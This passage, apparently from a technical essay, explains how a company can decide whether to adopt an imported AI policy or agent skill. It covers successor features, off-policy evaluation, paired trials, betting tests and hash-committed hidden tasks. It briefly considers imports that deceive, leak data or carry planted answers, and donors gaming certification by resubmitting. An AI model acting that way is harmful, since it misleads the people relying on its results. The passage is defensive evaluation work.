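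The company can lower this requirement if it has good reason to consider only a narrower class of imports, such as those from a donor whose work it can verify. Otherwise it needs evidence outside the import's control. It can get statements directly from the bank and compare payments with its own ledger, using software the import cannot change.

The server's answers can be evidence if the user can check them. Juba describes a computer with little memory that sends a problem to a cloud service. The computer gets a record of the computation and checks random steps, which takes far less memory than solving the problem. After enough checks, it can be confident that the whole record is consistent. The invoice company could require the import to list the purchase order behind each payment, then look up that order in its own records.

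Restarting the import makes some checks easier. A server with memory can adapt its answers to earlier questions, so the user may need a proof that holds up even if the server is actively trying to deceive it. A server that starts afresh for every question can't adapt this way, and Goldreich and colleagues show that a weaker kind of check is then enough for some problems. The company can often run an import from a fresh copy each time, but it must also prevent the import from saving notes elsewhere, and a restart does not hide clues such as the date.

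The recipient and donor don't need to share a goal. Goldreich and colleagues extend the theory to parties with different goals, and each party's guarantee requires only that the other's behaviour can help it achieve its own goal. The invoice company could therefore benefit from a procedure that the donor rewarded only for speed. If the procedure doesn't look for duplicates, the company can add its own check before releasing a payment. It doesn't need to find out why the procedure is fast or what else the donor wanted.

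The company has to state its own goal fully. To catch an import that copies invoices to an outside address, for example, it would have to include confidentiality in the goal and monitor network traffic independently of the import. It would also need a separate numerical estimate of the import's value, since a positive signal doesn't measure the size of the gain.

The delay in the signal then determines how much work the company can risk. Suppose it pays 50 invoices a day, averaging $200, and the bank's records arrive five days later. If it uses the import for every invoice, it could send 250 bad payments, worth $50,000, before the first records arrive. If it starts with two average invoices a day, it risks 10 payments, worth $2,000.

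## Scoring an imported policy by the recipient's own reward

Before relying on an import, the company can estimate how the import would compare with the existing agent by the company's own measure. It can apply its priorities to a breakdown of what the import does, or use past records to estimate how the import would have performed.

Both approaches come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and a reward is a numerical score for one step, based on the agent's objective. A policy's *value* is the average total reward from following it from a given situation onward. Rewards usually count for slightly less with each later step, as their weight is multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1.

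### Changing the weights

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward as a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable aspect of a step, such as whether it paid an invoice. If φ is the list of features and *w* the list of weights, then

**reward = φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …**

A value is a sum of rewards, and the weights are the same at every step, so

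**value = ψ · w**

where ψ lists the total of each feature that the policy can expect to accumulate. These totals are the policy's *successor features*. They describe what the policy does, and the weights describe what somebody wants. A recipient can therefore keep the totals and replace the donor's weights with its own.

Suppose 100 invoices arrive. The imported policy pays all 100, including 4 duplicates. The company's own agent pays 70, including 0.5 duplicates on average, and leaves the rest for a clerk. The donor counted only invoices processed, while the company thinks one duplicate cancels the benefit of ten processed invoices.

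| Weights (invoice, duplicate) | Import | Company's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's: (1, 0) | 100 | 70 |
| Company's: (1, −10) | 100 − 40 = 60 | 70 − 5 = 65 |

The imported policy scores higher than the other policy under the donor's weights but lower under the company's. The two tie when the penalty for one duplicate equals the reward for about 8.6 invoices, so the company only needs to decide whether a duplicate is worse than that, without setting an exact weight.

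An agent can learn the totals with the same methods that it uses to learn values, because they follow the same kind of equation:

**ψ now = φ for the next step + γ × average ψ in the situation that follows**

If the company finds it hard to state its weights, it can fit them to steps that it has already scored.

Barreto and colleagues tested the idea with an agent that collected objects in four connected rooms. The rewards for the three kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks. An agent with successor features earned more than twice as much reward per task as one that used an earlier method to reuse its old policies.

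That experiment changed only the rewards and kept the rooms the same. An import usually runs in a new environment too. If the company's suppliers send more repeat invoices than the donor's did, the import will make more duplicate payments than expected from the donor's totals, even if the donor measured them honestly. The company therefore has to measure the totals on its own invoices.

### When the features leave something out

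No choice of weights can make up for a missing feature. With only these two features, an import that leaked invoices would get the same score as one that didn't. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the main limitations of successor features. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees still hold when the features can't express the reward exactly, but they weaken as the mismatch grows.

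Learning the features from data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. The model learned one set of features for everyone and separate weights for each person. To adapt it to a new user, they kept the features and fitted only the weights. The users were simulated, and each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After being fitted to ten ranked pairs from a new user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's other preferences.

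The team also took features from a model that had learned from the same kind of data without distinguishing between people. Fitting weights to these features worked no better than ignoring individual differences. Training on the average opinion apparently discarded what the users disagreed about. A company that imports a donor's features could have the same problem if the donor never had to distinguish between careful and careless payments. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also models each user as a weighted combination of learned features, and it too relied heavily on simulated users.

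### Using each policy where it does best

The company doesn't have to choose one policy for every invoice. *Generalized policy improvement* compares all the available policies in each situation and takes the action with the highest value that any of them offers. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the value, by the recipient's weights, of taking action *a* in situation *s* and following policy *i* from then on. The combined policy chooses

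**the action a that maximises max(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a), …)**

Suppose 10 of the 100 invoices resemble an earlier payment, and all the duplicates are among them. The company's own agent pays 70% of each kind of invoice. The table shows the average reward per invoice with the company's weights, treating each invoice as a separate task.

| Kind of invoice | Number | Import | Company's own agent | Better choice |
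|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 1.0 | 0.7 | Import |
| Resembles an earlier payment | 10 | −3.0 | 0.2 | Own agent |
| Total reward | 100 | 60 | 65 | 92 |

The import loses to the company's agent overall but is still worth having, because the combined policy scores 92.

In the 2016 paper, Barreto and colleagues prove that if all the values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as the best of the original policies in every situation. Suppose an agent uses the rule once, then follows the original policy under which the chosen action had the highest value. It does at least as well as it would by following any of the originals from the start, because the rule chose the highest value available. Using the rule again at the next step can't lower the value, because the agent either keeps the same continuation or replaces it with one that is at least as good. The same is true of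 each later step, and an agent that uses the rule at every step is following the combined policy.

In practice the values are estimates. If each one is within ε of the truth, the guarantee becomes

**value of combined policy ≥ value of best original policy − 2ε / (1 − γ)**

The denominator appears because an error can lead to a bad choice at every step. If γ is 0.95 and ε is 0.1, the combined policy could be up to 4 points worse than the best original.

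A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best policy possible for the recipient's weights. It assumes that each original policy is the best possible for its own donor's weights. The loss is then at most

**2 / (1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance to the nearest donor's weights + ε)**

where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature list, treated as a vector. This supports the intuition that a recipient should look for donors with similar objectives, but the limit can be too loose to help. The donor's weights of (1, 0) are 10 away from the company's (1, −10). If each step handles one invoice, φ_max is about 1.41, and with γ at 0.95 the limit is about 566 points even without estimation errors. The rewards run from −9 to 1 per step, so no two policies could differ by more than 200.

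Taking the maximum also favours policies whose value is overestimated. If the donor wrongly reported that its policy made no duplicate payments, the company would expect a reward of 1.0 on every invoice and always use the import. It would then earn 60 instead of the 65 it could have earned without the import. Because overestimates could affect the choice of policy, Barreto and colleagues had their agent keep updating the totals of whichever policy determined its action. The company can do the same by counting duplicates in its own ledger.

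*Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to language models, one token at a time. Each model was trained for a different reward, which the recipient can't see. The method takes ten candidate tokens from each model and, for each token, estimates how well the full response would score on the recipient's reward if the model that proposed the token wrote the rest. It then subtracts a penalty for straying from a reference model, keeps the token with the highest score and repeats.

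In seven set-ups, GPT-4 rated the combined response at least as good as a single model's in 55% to 72% of comparisons. These figures include ties, so at the low end the single model still won 45% of the time. Combining two similar models did poorly, as one would expect if neither has strengths the other lacks.

### Estimating value from past records

The company may already have thousands of records of its own agent handling invoices. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records of one policy to estimate the value of another, without letting the new policy act. The basic method, importance weighting, gives more weight to records that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. For *n* records with total rewards R₁ to Rₙ,

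**estimate = (R₁ρ₁ + R₂ρ₂ + … + Rₙρₙ) / n**

The weight ρ for a record is a product with one factor for each step:

**factor = import's probability of the recorded action ÷ own agent's probability of it**

The suppliers and the bank also affect how likely a record is, but they respond to an action the same way whichever policy chose it. Their probabilities therefore cancel, and the company doesn't need to model their behaviour.

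Suppose the company has 100 records of invoices that resembled an earlier payment. For each invoice, its agent either checked past payments or skipped the check, then either paid the invoice or held it for a clerk. The agent skipped the check 20% of the time and paid 50% of the time. The company runs the import on the same invoices without letting it act, and finds that it would skip the check 80% of the time and pay 90% of the time. A record in which the agent skipped the check and paid therefore has a weight of (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 7.2.

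| Recorded actions | Records | Average reward | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip, pay | 10 | −1 | 7.2 | −72 |
| Check, pay | 40 | 1 | 0.45 | 18 |
| Skip, hold | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Check, hold | 40 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Two of the ten unchecked payments were duplicates, which is why their average reward is −1. The products add up to −54, so the estimate for the import is −0.54 per invoice, compared with 0.30 for the company's own agent. The company did not have to let the import make a payment to learn that it would do badly on these invoices.

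If the company never logged its agent's probabilities, it can estimate them from the records. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that this often gives a more accurate result than using the true probabilities. The estimated probabilities correct for actions that appear too often or too rarely in the records by chance.

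### Actions missing from the records

Importance weighting can't evaluate an action that the recipient never took. Suppose the company's agent had always checked past payments, paying 50 of the 100 invoices and holding 50. The weights would be 0.36 and 0.04, giving an estimate of 0.18. The import would seem mildly useful because the records contain none of the unchecked payments it would make, but its true value would still be −0.54.

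An average weight far from 1 is a sign of a problem. Here it is 0.20, because 80% of the import's behaviour has no counterpart in the records.

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows that the estimate is too low, on average, if no reward total is below zero. The company can meet this condition by rescaling its rewards so that the worst result, a duplicate payment, counts as 0 and the best as 1. A missing action then counts as the worst possible result. On the original scale, the estimate becomes −7.0, which is safely below −0.54 but too pessimistic to be of much use.

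### Why long tasks need so many records

The weights multiply at every step, so a few records can come to dominate the estimate. Suppose each step has two possible actions. The company's agent chooses each half the time, while the import chooses one of them 80% of the time. The factor for each step is then 1.6 or 0.4, and the average of its square is 1.36. After *T* steps, the variance of the weight is

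**1.36^T − 1**

If every record had a reward of 1, the correct estimate would be 1. The next table shows how many records the company would need for a typical error of 0.1.

| Steps per record | Variance of the weight | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 85 |
| 10 | 20.6 | about 2,100 |
| 20 | 468 | about 47,000 |
| 50 | 4.8 million | about 475 million |

*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that the variance of this basic method grows exponentially with the number of steps under mild assumptions. One alternative weights each reward only by the actions that came before it, since later actions can't have affected it. This sometimes reduces the growth to roughly the square of the number of steps, but in one of the paper's two-step examples it raises the variance from 0.12 to 0.24.

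Other methods accept some error in exchange for stability. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records introduces bias but can greatly reduce variance. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) leaves out steps where the choice of action doesn't affect the result. *Doubly robust* methods predict the policy's value and use the weighted records only to correct that prediction. Thomas and Brunskill extended this approach in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* and often reduced the squared error by orders of magnitude.

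A company deciding whether to adopt an import may care less about the best estimate of its value than about a lower bound that the true value almost certainly exceeds. Standard formulas for this bound depend on the largest possible weighted reward. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh tested one formula on 100,000 records of a simulated car climbing a hill, with 20 steps per record and total rewards scaled from 0 to 1. The largest weighted reward they observed was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion, so the formula gave a lower bound of −5,831,000.

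Their own method caps every weighted reward at a threshold *c*. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound for the capped average is also valid for the true one. Let *m* and *V* be the mean and variance of the capped rewards, and δ the accepted chance of error. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

**true value ≥ m − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))**

A low cap discards real reward and a high cap enlarges the last term, so the method uses a twentieth of the records to choose the cap and the rest to calculate the bound. On the car records, the 95% lower bound was 0.154, close to the sample average of 0.191.

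The method was also tested on a simulator built from a large company's website data. A policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. It took 2 million records to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but a company that processes 50 invoices a day would need more than a century to collect that many records.

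*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh) turns such bounds into a rule for accepting new policies. The user sets a minimum value and a probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. The invoice company could set the minimum at its current agent's value. If it had few records, it would probably have to keep that agent.

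### Language-model agents

Language models make importance weighting harder because even one response can contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own factor. Many commercial models also don't reveal the probabilities. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, avoid them by comparing responses by meaning. Their method starts with responses from an old model that people have scored, and unscored responses from a new model. Smaller language models act as judges and score both sets. The estimate is

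**average judge score for the new responses + weighted average of (human score − judge score) for the old responses**

The second term corrects the judges' mistakes, giving more weight to mistakes on old responses that resemble the new ones.

The team estimated how often people would prefer a model's responses to those of its rivals. Across eight tests, the average error ranged from 0.01 to 0.10, compared with 0.26 to 0.41 for importance weighting with estimated probabilities. The results varied considerably between repetitions on one of the two datasets.

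The invoice company could have the imported policy draft payments for old invoices and use its clerks' verdicts on its own agent's drafts to correct the judges. But the correction would miss a new kind of mistake if the judges overlooked it and the company's agent had never made anything like it. The method also covers only single responses, not tasks in which each action affects what the agent sees next.

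For longer tasks, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, train a simulator on past records. The new agent chooses an action, the simulator predicts what the agent would see next and the reward it would receive, and this repeats until the task ends. The team tested the method on question answering, science exercises, household tasks and online shopping. The ratios between the new and old agents' probabilities ranged over roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, which is far too wide a range for importance weighting to work.

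The team checked whether the simulator ranked agents in the same order as real runs. A rank correlation of 1 means the order matches perfectly, and −1 means it is reversed. The average correlation over six tests was 0.82 for the simulator and −0.61 for importance weighting. But most tests ranked five versions of one agent, which acted at random 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Telling these apart is probably easier than choosing between two competent agents, and with so few versions the results are uncertain. In one household test, the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00.

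A correct ranking also doesn't show how large the difference is, so the company can't use it to estimate the gain per task, which it needs to decide whether an import is worthwhile. Liu and colleagues suggest using the simulator to narrow down the candidates, then doing a small number of live runs on the highest-ranked agents or those hardest to tell apart.

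## Testing an import in paired trials

A simulator can narrow the field, but the company still has to see how its own agent performs with the import. In a paired trial, the agent attempts each task twice, once with the import and once without it, and the same verifier scores both attempts. The invoice company can use copies of real invoices and block the payments before they reach the bank. A task is a win if the agent succeeds only with the import, a loss if it succeeds only without it, and a tie if both attempts succeed or both fail. For pass-or-fail scores,

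**lift = (wins − losses) ÷ number of tasks**

Both sides get the same tasks, so neither gets easier invoices. The tasks should be new to the donor, because a procedure tuned on them would look better than it is. The two sides should run over the same period, in random order, because a provider may update the underlying model from one day to the next.

Even a skill that looks relevant needs a paired trial. *Prompt2Skill* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with and without a published skill chosen for reading comprehension, and all five scored lower with it. The smallest model's score fell from 20.7% to 4.8%.

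### What an average hides

Suppose the company's agent handles 150 of 200 trial invoices correctly, and the company tries two imports.

| | Import A | Import B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 12 | 40 |
| Losses | 2 | 30 |
| Invoices handled correctly | 160 | 160 |
| Lift | 5 points | 5 points |
| Share of the original 150 that now fail | 1.3% | 20% |
| Chance that a useless import does at least this well | 0.6% | 14% |

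The averages are identical, but import B causes 30 regressions, including on invoices that the clerks may have stopped checking because the agent always got them right. Its lead is also more likely to be luck. If an import is useless, each win or loss is like a coin flip, and 40 heads in 70 flips is much less surprising than 12 in 14.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, studied agents that repeatedly edit their own skills. These edits are not imports, but the decision is similar, since the agent must either replace its current procedure or keep it. An existing system, SkillOpt, keeps any edit that raises the average score on a set of validation tasks. The team's rule instead counts *w* wins and *ℓ* losses, and lets the user decide that each loss cancels *λ* wins. It keeps an edit only if all of these hold:

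- **w > λ × ℓ**
- the chance of at least *w* wins is below a chosen level, if each win or loss had been a win with probability **λ ÷ (1 + λ)**
- **ℓ ÷ (tasks solved before the edit)** is no higher than a chosen cap

With *λ* at 1 and a level of 5%, eight wins and no losses would pass the middle condition, but five wins and three losses would not. With *λ* at 2, even import A would fail that condition, because the chance rises to 10.5%. A company that gives losses twice the weight therefore needs a longer trial.

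The team compared the two rules with four models on five benchmarks, using the same optimizer and number of proposed edits. The new rule lowered the regression rate in 19 of the 20 settings and matched the old rule in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on OfficeQA, a set of business reasoning tasks, the rate fell from 42.8% to 0%, and the final score rose from 32.9 to 45.1. Final scores were higher in all 20 settings, so the new rule must have let useful edits through rather than avoiding regressions by rejecting every edit. The average gain was 8.7 points, of which the task-by-task comparison contributed 6.2 and the significance condition 2.5.

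However, Wang and colleagues reused the same validation tasks for every edit, so the more edits the agent tries, the more likely it is to accept one that passed by luck. Prompt2Skill tests each round of edits on a fresh batch of tasks and uses a separate, frozen set only once, to choose the final skill.

A single loss can also be bad luck, since an agent may fail a task it usually completes. *EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each task several times. It counts a stable regression only if the agent succeeds every time without the change and fails every time with it, and it rejects a change that causes too many stable regressions. It also checks that the gain appears in enough of the repeated runs, that the gain doesn't come from an unusually poor baseline, and that the change causes no serious harm on separate validation tasks. Removing the limit on regressions lowered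 final test scores in all nine settings, by an average of 6.4 points. Weakening or removing each of the other checks lowered scores by 3.5 to 5.0 points.

A limit on losses also raises the average, probably because every later edit builds on the accepted ones, so an agent that accepts a harmful edit early has to work around it or repair it. A company that adopts one import and then leaves it alone should not expect the same gain. It would use the limit to protect work that already goes well.

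### Keeping the tests

A company can reuse what it learns from one trial when the donor sends an updated version. In *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes eight tests for each skill from records of past successes and failures. Some tests check the result, some check the steps, and others check that a known mistake does not recur. A candidate that fails badly is rejected by rule, and one that fails less seriously is repaired and retested on the same tests.

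Testing the steps would be especially useful to the invoice company. If a trial contains no duplicate invoices, an import that never looks up past payments can get every result right, but a test that requires the look-up would still catch the omission.

Yi and colleagues tried the method with four systems for evolving skills on three benchmarks. Accuracy on old tasks was 8.3 to 11.4 points higher than with unrestricted editing, while accuracy on new tasks was 0.8 to 1.5 points lower. When the tests stayed fixed during repairs, 9% of the repaired versions that passed caused regressions on other old tasks, compared with 24% when the system could see the candidate while rewriting the tests.

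The tests mainly protect tasks similar to the ones they cover. An old task lost reward after 4.0% of accepted updates if it resembled one of the tests, and after 18% if it didn't. The method was also worse at judging changes that involve irreversible actions. It scored 0.61 on these, compared with 0.90 in the main audit, on a scale that combines missed regressions and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

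### How large a lift is convincing?

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives a cautious rule for trials in which the recipient fixes the number of tasks in advance. The company chooses the gain it wants and the error rate *δ*, which is the highest acceptable chance of adopting an import that doesn't deliver that gain. It also sets an allowance for any mismatch between the trial and its real objective. With *m* pairs of attempts, it adopts the import when

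**average difference > desired gain + mismatch allowance + √(2 ln(1/δ) ÷ m)**

The last term allows for luck in the choice of tasks. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to *m* independent differences that each lie between −1 and 1. The chance that their average exceeds the true value by *t* or more is at most e^(−mt²/2). Setting this bound equal to *δ* and solving for *t* gives the term in the formula.

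For 200 pairs and an error rate of 5%, the term is √(5.99 ÷ 200), or about 0.17. Even if the company wants only some positive gain and makes no allowance for mismatch, the import needs at least 35 more wins than losses. Imports A and B each have ten more. Li and colleagues measured an average lift of 16.6 points in SkillsBench, which would fall just short. The rule is demanding because it uses only the range of the differences and ignores the number of ties, so import A fails despite 12 wins and 2 losses. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 2,400 pairs.

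The test must be even stricter when the company tries several imports. If it tried 20 useless imports and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Lu shows that the overall chance of a false acceptance is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual decisions. The company can therefore keep the overall chance to at most 5% by testing each of the 20 imports at 0.25%, which raises the last term from 0.17 to 0.24 for 200 pairs.

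### The mismatch allowance

The mismatch allowance is the largest amount by which the trial could overstate the import's gain in real work. Lu describes a small program that looks up an item in a three-item list and should return a default value for any position outside the list. A partial repair passes all four tests in one suite, which use positions 0, 2, 3 and 4, but returns the last item at position −1. Repeating those four tests a million times would increase confidence in a faulty repair.

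A theorem by Ni and colleagues separates two sources of mismatch. The trial tasks may differ from the real ones, and the trial's scorer may not match the real objective. Suppose 5% of the company's real invoices are of kinds the trial omits, and the scorer is wrong about 3% of the trial invoices. Each procedure's score could then be off by up to 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. Comparing two procedures requires an allowance of 0.16, because their errors may be in opposite directions.

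| Pairs | Sampling error at 5% | Mismatch allowance | Lift needed for any real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 2,400 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 60,000 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The company can't get the figure of 0.16 from the trials, however many it runs, because they all have the same gaps in their tasks and the same faults in their scorer. Instead, clerks could recheck a random sample of the scorer's verdicts, and the company could compare the trial invoices with a random sample from a recent month. If the company cares about confidentiality but neither the clerks nor the scorer check for leaks, an allowance based on these checks will still be too small.

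### A bet against the useless import

A company would rather not process 2,400 test invoices if the import is obviously good after 50. But if it repeats an ordinary significance test as the results arrive, each repeat is another chance for a useless import to pass by luck. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, simulated this with the t-test, a standard test of whether an average differs from zero. They set the test to wrongly admit a useless skill 5% of the time, but when they repeated it after every task from the tenth onward, it admitted useless skills 20.0% to 34.5% of the time.

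They recommend a betting test instead. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar and, before each task, bets part of it that the import will win. Let *D* be 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and let *λ* be the size of the bet. After each task,

**new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × D ÷ 2)**

With a constant bet of one half, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.25, a loss multiplies it by 0.75 and a tie leaves it unchanged. The tester admits the import as soon as the wealth reaches $20, which is the starting dollar divided by the 5% error rate. Thirteen straight wins bring the wealth to $18.19, and a fourteenth brings it to $22.74. Thirty wins and 10 losses would also be enough, bringing it to about $45.

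Stopping early is safe because a useless import gives the tester a fair bet. A win and a loss are equally likely, so the average multiplier is (1.25 + 0.75) ÷ 2 = 1. The expected wealth after the next task therefore always equals the current wealth, and no stopping rule can raise the average above the starting $1. If more than 5% of useless imports reached $20, a tester who always stopped there would average more than 0.05 × $20 = $1, which is impossible. So at most 5% of useless imports ever reach $20, however often the tester checks. If the import is harmful, the wealth tends to shrink.

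This protection makes it harder for an import to pass. Import A would never have reached $20, because even if all 12 wins had come first, the wealth would have peaked at $14.55. A bet of one half is also rather small. Larger bets grow the wealth faster when an import is good but lose more on each loss. Chettupalli and Dingari therefore divide the dollar among many bet sizes, so that the most successful bets come to make up most of the total. They also run a second bet that the lift is below 5 points, and stop the trial for futility if that bet pays off.

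In simulations, a fixed-size test needed 137 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a lift of 10 points. The betting test averaged 148 tasks when the skill had that lift and 227 when the skill was useless. The betting test needed fewer tasks on average than the fixed-size test when the skill was more helpful and the tester wanted fewer misses: 64 compared with 96, for a 95% chance of detecting a lift of 16.6 points.

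The argument assumes that a useless import has no edge on the next task, whatever happened on the earlier ones. Suppose a coin flip before the trial decides whether the import wins or loses every task. Its average lift is zero, but it passes half the time. Shared memory or stored answers could also link tasks, so the agent should start each task fresh. The tester must also apply the same rule for discarding failed runs to both sides. When Chettupalli and Dingari discarded 20% of the import's losses as if they were software faults, false admissions rose from 2.9% to 9.9%.

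### Old baselines and repeated attempts

In the simulations, running the agents with and without the import at the same time mattered more than the choice of test. A company might try to halve the cost of a trial by comparing the import with a stored result from its old agent. In one simulation, the provider had improved its model since the stored run, so a useless skill appeared to help. The tests admitted it 65% to 99% of the time, and the recommended betting test did so 66% of the time. When both agents ran together and the model changed for both midway, the betting test admitted only 2.5% of useless skills.

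A donor can also get a useless skill admitted by making small edits and resubmitting it. In the simulations, the betting test admitted a useless skill about 2.7% of the time, so the chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts was 1 − 0.973^20, or about 42%.

The tester can prevent this by dividing the 5% among all the attempts that the skill might ever make. Chettupalli and Dingari give attempt *k* an error rate of

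**0.05 × k^(−1.6) ÷ 2.29**

The significance threshold is 2.2% for the first attempt, 0.72% for the second and 0.38% for the third, and the thresholds never add up to more than 5%. With this schedule, a useless skill passed within 20 attempts only 2.4% of the time.

The protection also slows down honest donors, though not by much. The threshold rises from $20 to about $46 on the first attempt and $139 on the second, but wealth grows exponentially for a good skill. With a bet of one half, the first attempt needs 18 straight wins instead of 14, and the second needs 23. For a typical helpful skill from SkillsBench, a donor who succeeds on the first attempt needs about 63 tasks, compared with about 49 without the protection.

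Chettupalli and Dingari also proved a lower limit on the number of extra tasks this protection requires, for tests whose rules for each attempt are set in advance. Apart from a small constant, the limit is the entropy of the number of attempts divided by the information each task provides. Entropy measures how unpredictable a quantity is, so protection requires the fewest extra tasks when the tester knows roughly how many attempts an honest donor will need. The protection depends on recognising a new version of an old skill, because a donor who returns under another name gets the first attempt's error rate again.

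### How few skills have enough evidence

Most published skills have too few recorded trials to pass this kind of test. SWE-Skills-Bench has only ten pairs of results for each of its 392 combinations of skill and configuration, and the betting test could not certify any of them. SkillsBench has 18 pairs per skill, and the betting test admitted 17 of its 87 skills when applied to each one separately. A registry also needs to limit the share of useless skills among those it admits. Under a rule that does this as skills arrive one by one, the number admitted fell to 2.4 on average.

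The other skills may still be useful. Chettupalli and Dingari certified 21 skills when they analyzed the finished SkillsBench data just once, without having to allow for early stopping or resubmission. When they repeated that analysis on half of the configurations, the skills it picked had an average lift of 57 points in the other half.

By their estimate, certifying the median helpful skill would take 56 tasks, or 127 with the rule for the whole library. At 50 invoices a day, the company could collect that many in one to three days. The estimate is optimistic because it includes only skills with a positive recorded lift and treats results from different configurations as if they were from different tasks. An import with a smaller lift would need a longer trial.

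### Hidden tasks fixed by commitment

A trial is worthless if the donor has seen the answers. Keeping the tasks secret prevents that, but then outsiders can't tell whether the tester picked tasks to suit the result it wanted. Chettupalli and Dingari deal with both problems by having a program generate the tasks from a random number that doesn't exist until the skill is final. They use *hashes*, which are short fingerprints of data. Anyone can check that a file matches its hash, but nobody can feasibly work backward from the hash or find a different file that matches. The trial proceeds as follows:

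1. The donor submits the skill, and the registry publishes its hash.
2. The tester chooses a secret number and publishes a hash of that number together with the rules of the trial, including the error rate and the maximum number of tasks.
3. A public service releases a random number that nobody could have known during the earlier steps.
4. A program combines the secret number with the public one and generates the tasks from the result.
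5. After the trial, the tester reveals the secret number, so that anyone can regenerate the tasks and recalculate the decision.

The donor can't prepare for tasks that don't exist yet. The tester can't select favourable tasks without controlling the public number. An abandoned trial's hash stays on record, so the tester can't hide the trial. In the live trials described below, changing a single recorded grade made the final check fail.

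A generator also provides the hundreds of fresh tasks that a trial may need. The invoice company could write one that produces invoices with known errors and a realistic share of duplicates. But generated invoices may be tidier than real ones, so using them to prevent leaks could increase the mismatch allowance.

### Trials on live models

Chettupalli and Dingari ran the full procedure with Claude Haiku 5.5 and the open-weight model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In one set of tasks, the agent analysed website access logs that followed two house conventions it couldn't infer from the data. One skill explained the conventions, a second stated them wrongly, and a third was a placebo text of similar length that didn't help with the task. The fourth was the same placebo with a planted leak, a table of answers to 300 public example tasks.

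They also tested skills that other people had published, such as one for formatting references in APA style and one for writing news in Associated Press (AP) style. The next table shows some of the results for Haiku.

| Text given to the agent | Tasks until decision | Passes with it | Passes without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct log conventions | 28 | 28 | 0 | Admitted |
| Wrong log conventions | 150 | 9 | 11 | Refused |
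| Log placebo | 209 | 12 | 11 | Refused |
| Log placebo with leaked answers | 191 | 12 | 12 | Refused |
| Published APA skill | 72 | 71 | 61 | Admitted |
| Published AP skill | 13 | 11 | 1 | Admitted |
| AP placebo | 44 | 9 | 1 | Admitted |

The leaked answers gave no advantage because the trial used none of the public examples. If it had reused them, the agent could have copied the answers, and the skill might have looked excellent.

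The AP placebo was general advice about news writing and contained none of the rules the verifier checked. Chettupalli and Dingari suspect that it cued conventions the models had already learned. Admitting it was not an error, because it raised the pass rate and the trial measures only whether a text helps, not why it helps.

The researchers had designed all of these tasks themselves, so they also used an existing mathematics question generator from Google DeepMind. None of the three published mathematics skills they tried helped either model, and the test rejected all three. With Nemotron, a skill containing deliberately wrong shortcuts raised the pass rate by 5.7 points. It told the model to trust short rules over long calculations, and the share of answers that hit the model's length limit fell from 35% to 1%. The trial reached its maximum of 600 tasks without admitting this skill. Replays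 of the results suggest that it would typically have needed about 1,200 tasks, so a rejection can mean that the trial was too short.

This study tested five skills on two models for a total of $6.58. At such prices, the testing cost *c* in the company's calculation could be a few dollars, not counting the work of writing a task generator and a verifier.

### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate from this procedure applies to one version of a skill, used by one agent on one kind of generated task. It also depends on the model as the provider served it during the trial, so the company needs a new trial after a major model update.

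The certificate is better evidence that the skill helps than of how much it helps. A trial that stops when the results look good will usually stop during a lucky run. In the simulations, when the true lift was 5 points, the lift measured at admission was on average 67% too high, or more than 3 points. The guaranteed lower limit underestimates the lift, because it is barely above zero at admission. To estimate *g*, the gain per task, the company should continue the trial after admission.

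An import with a positive lift can still cause individual regressions. The betting test weighs wins against losses, so an import that fixed four invoices for every three it broke would eventually pass. The company has to set a separate limit on losses.

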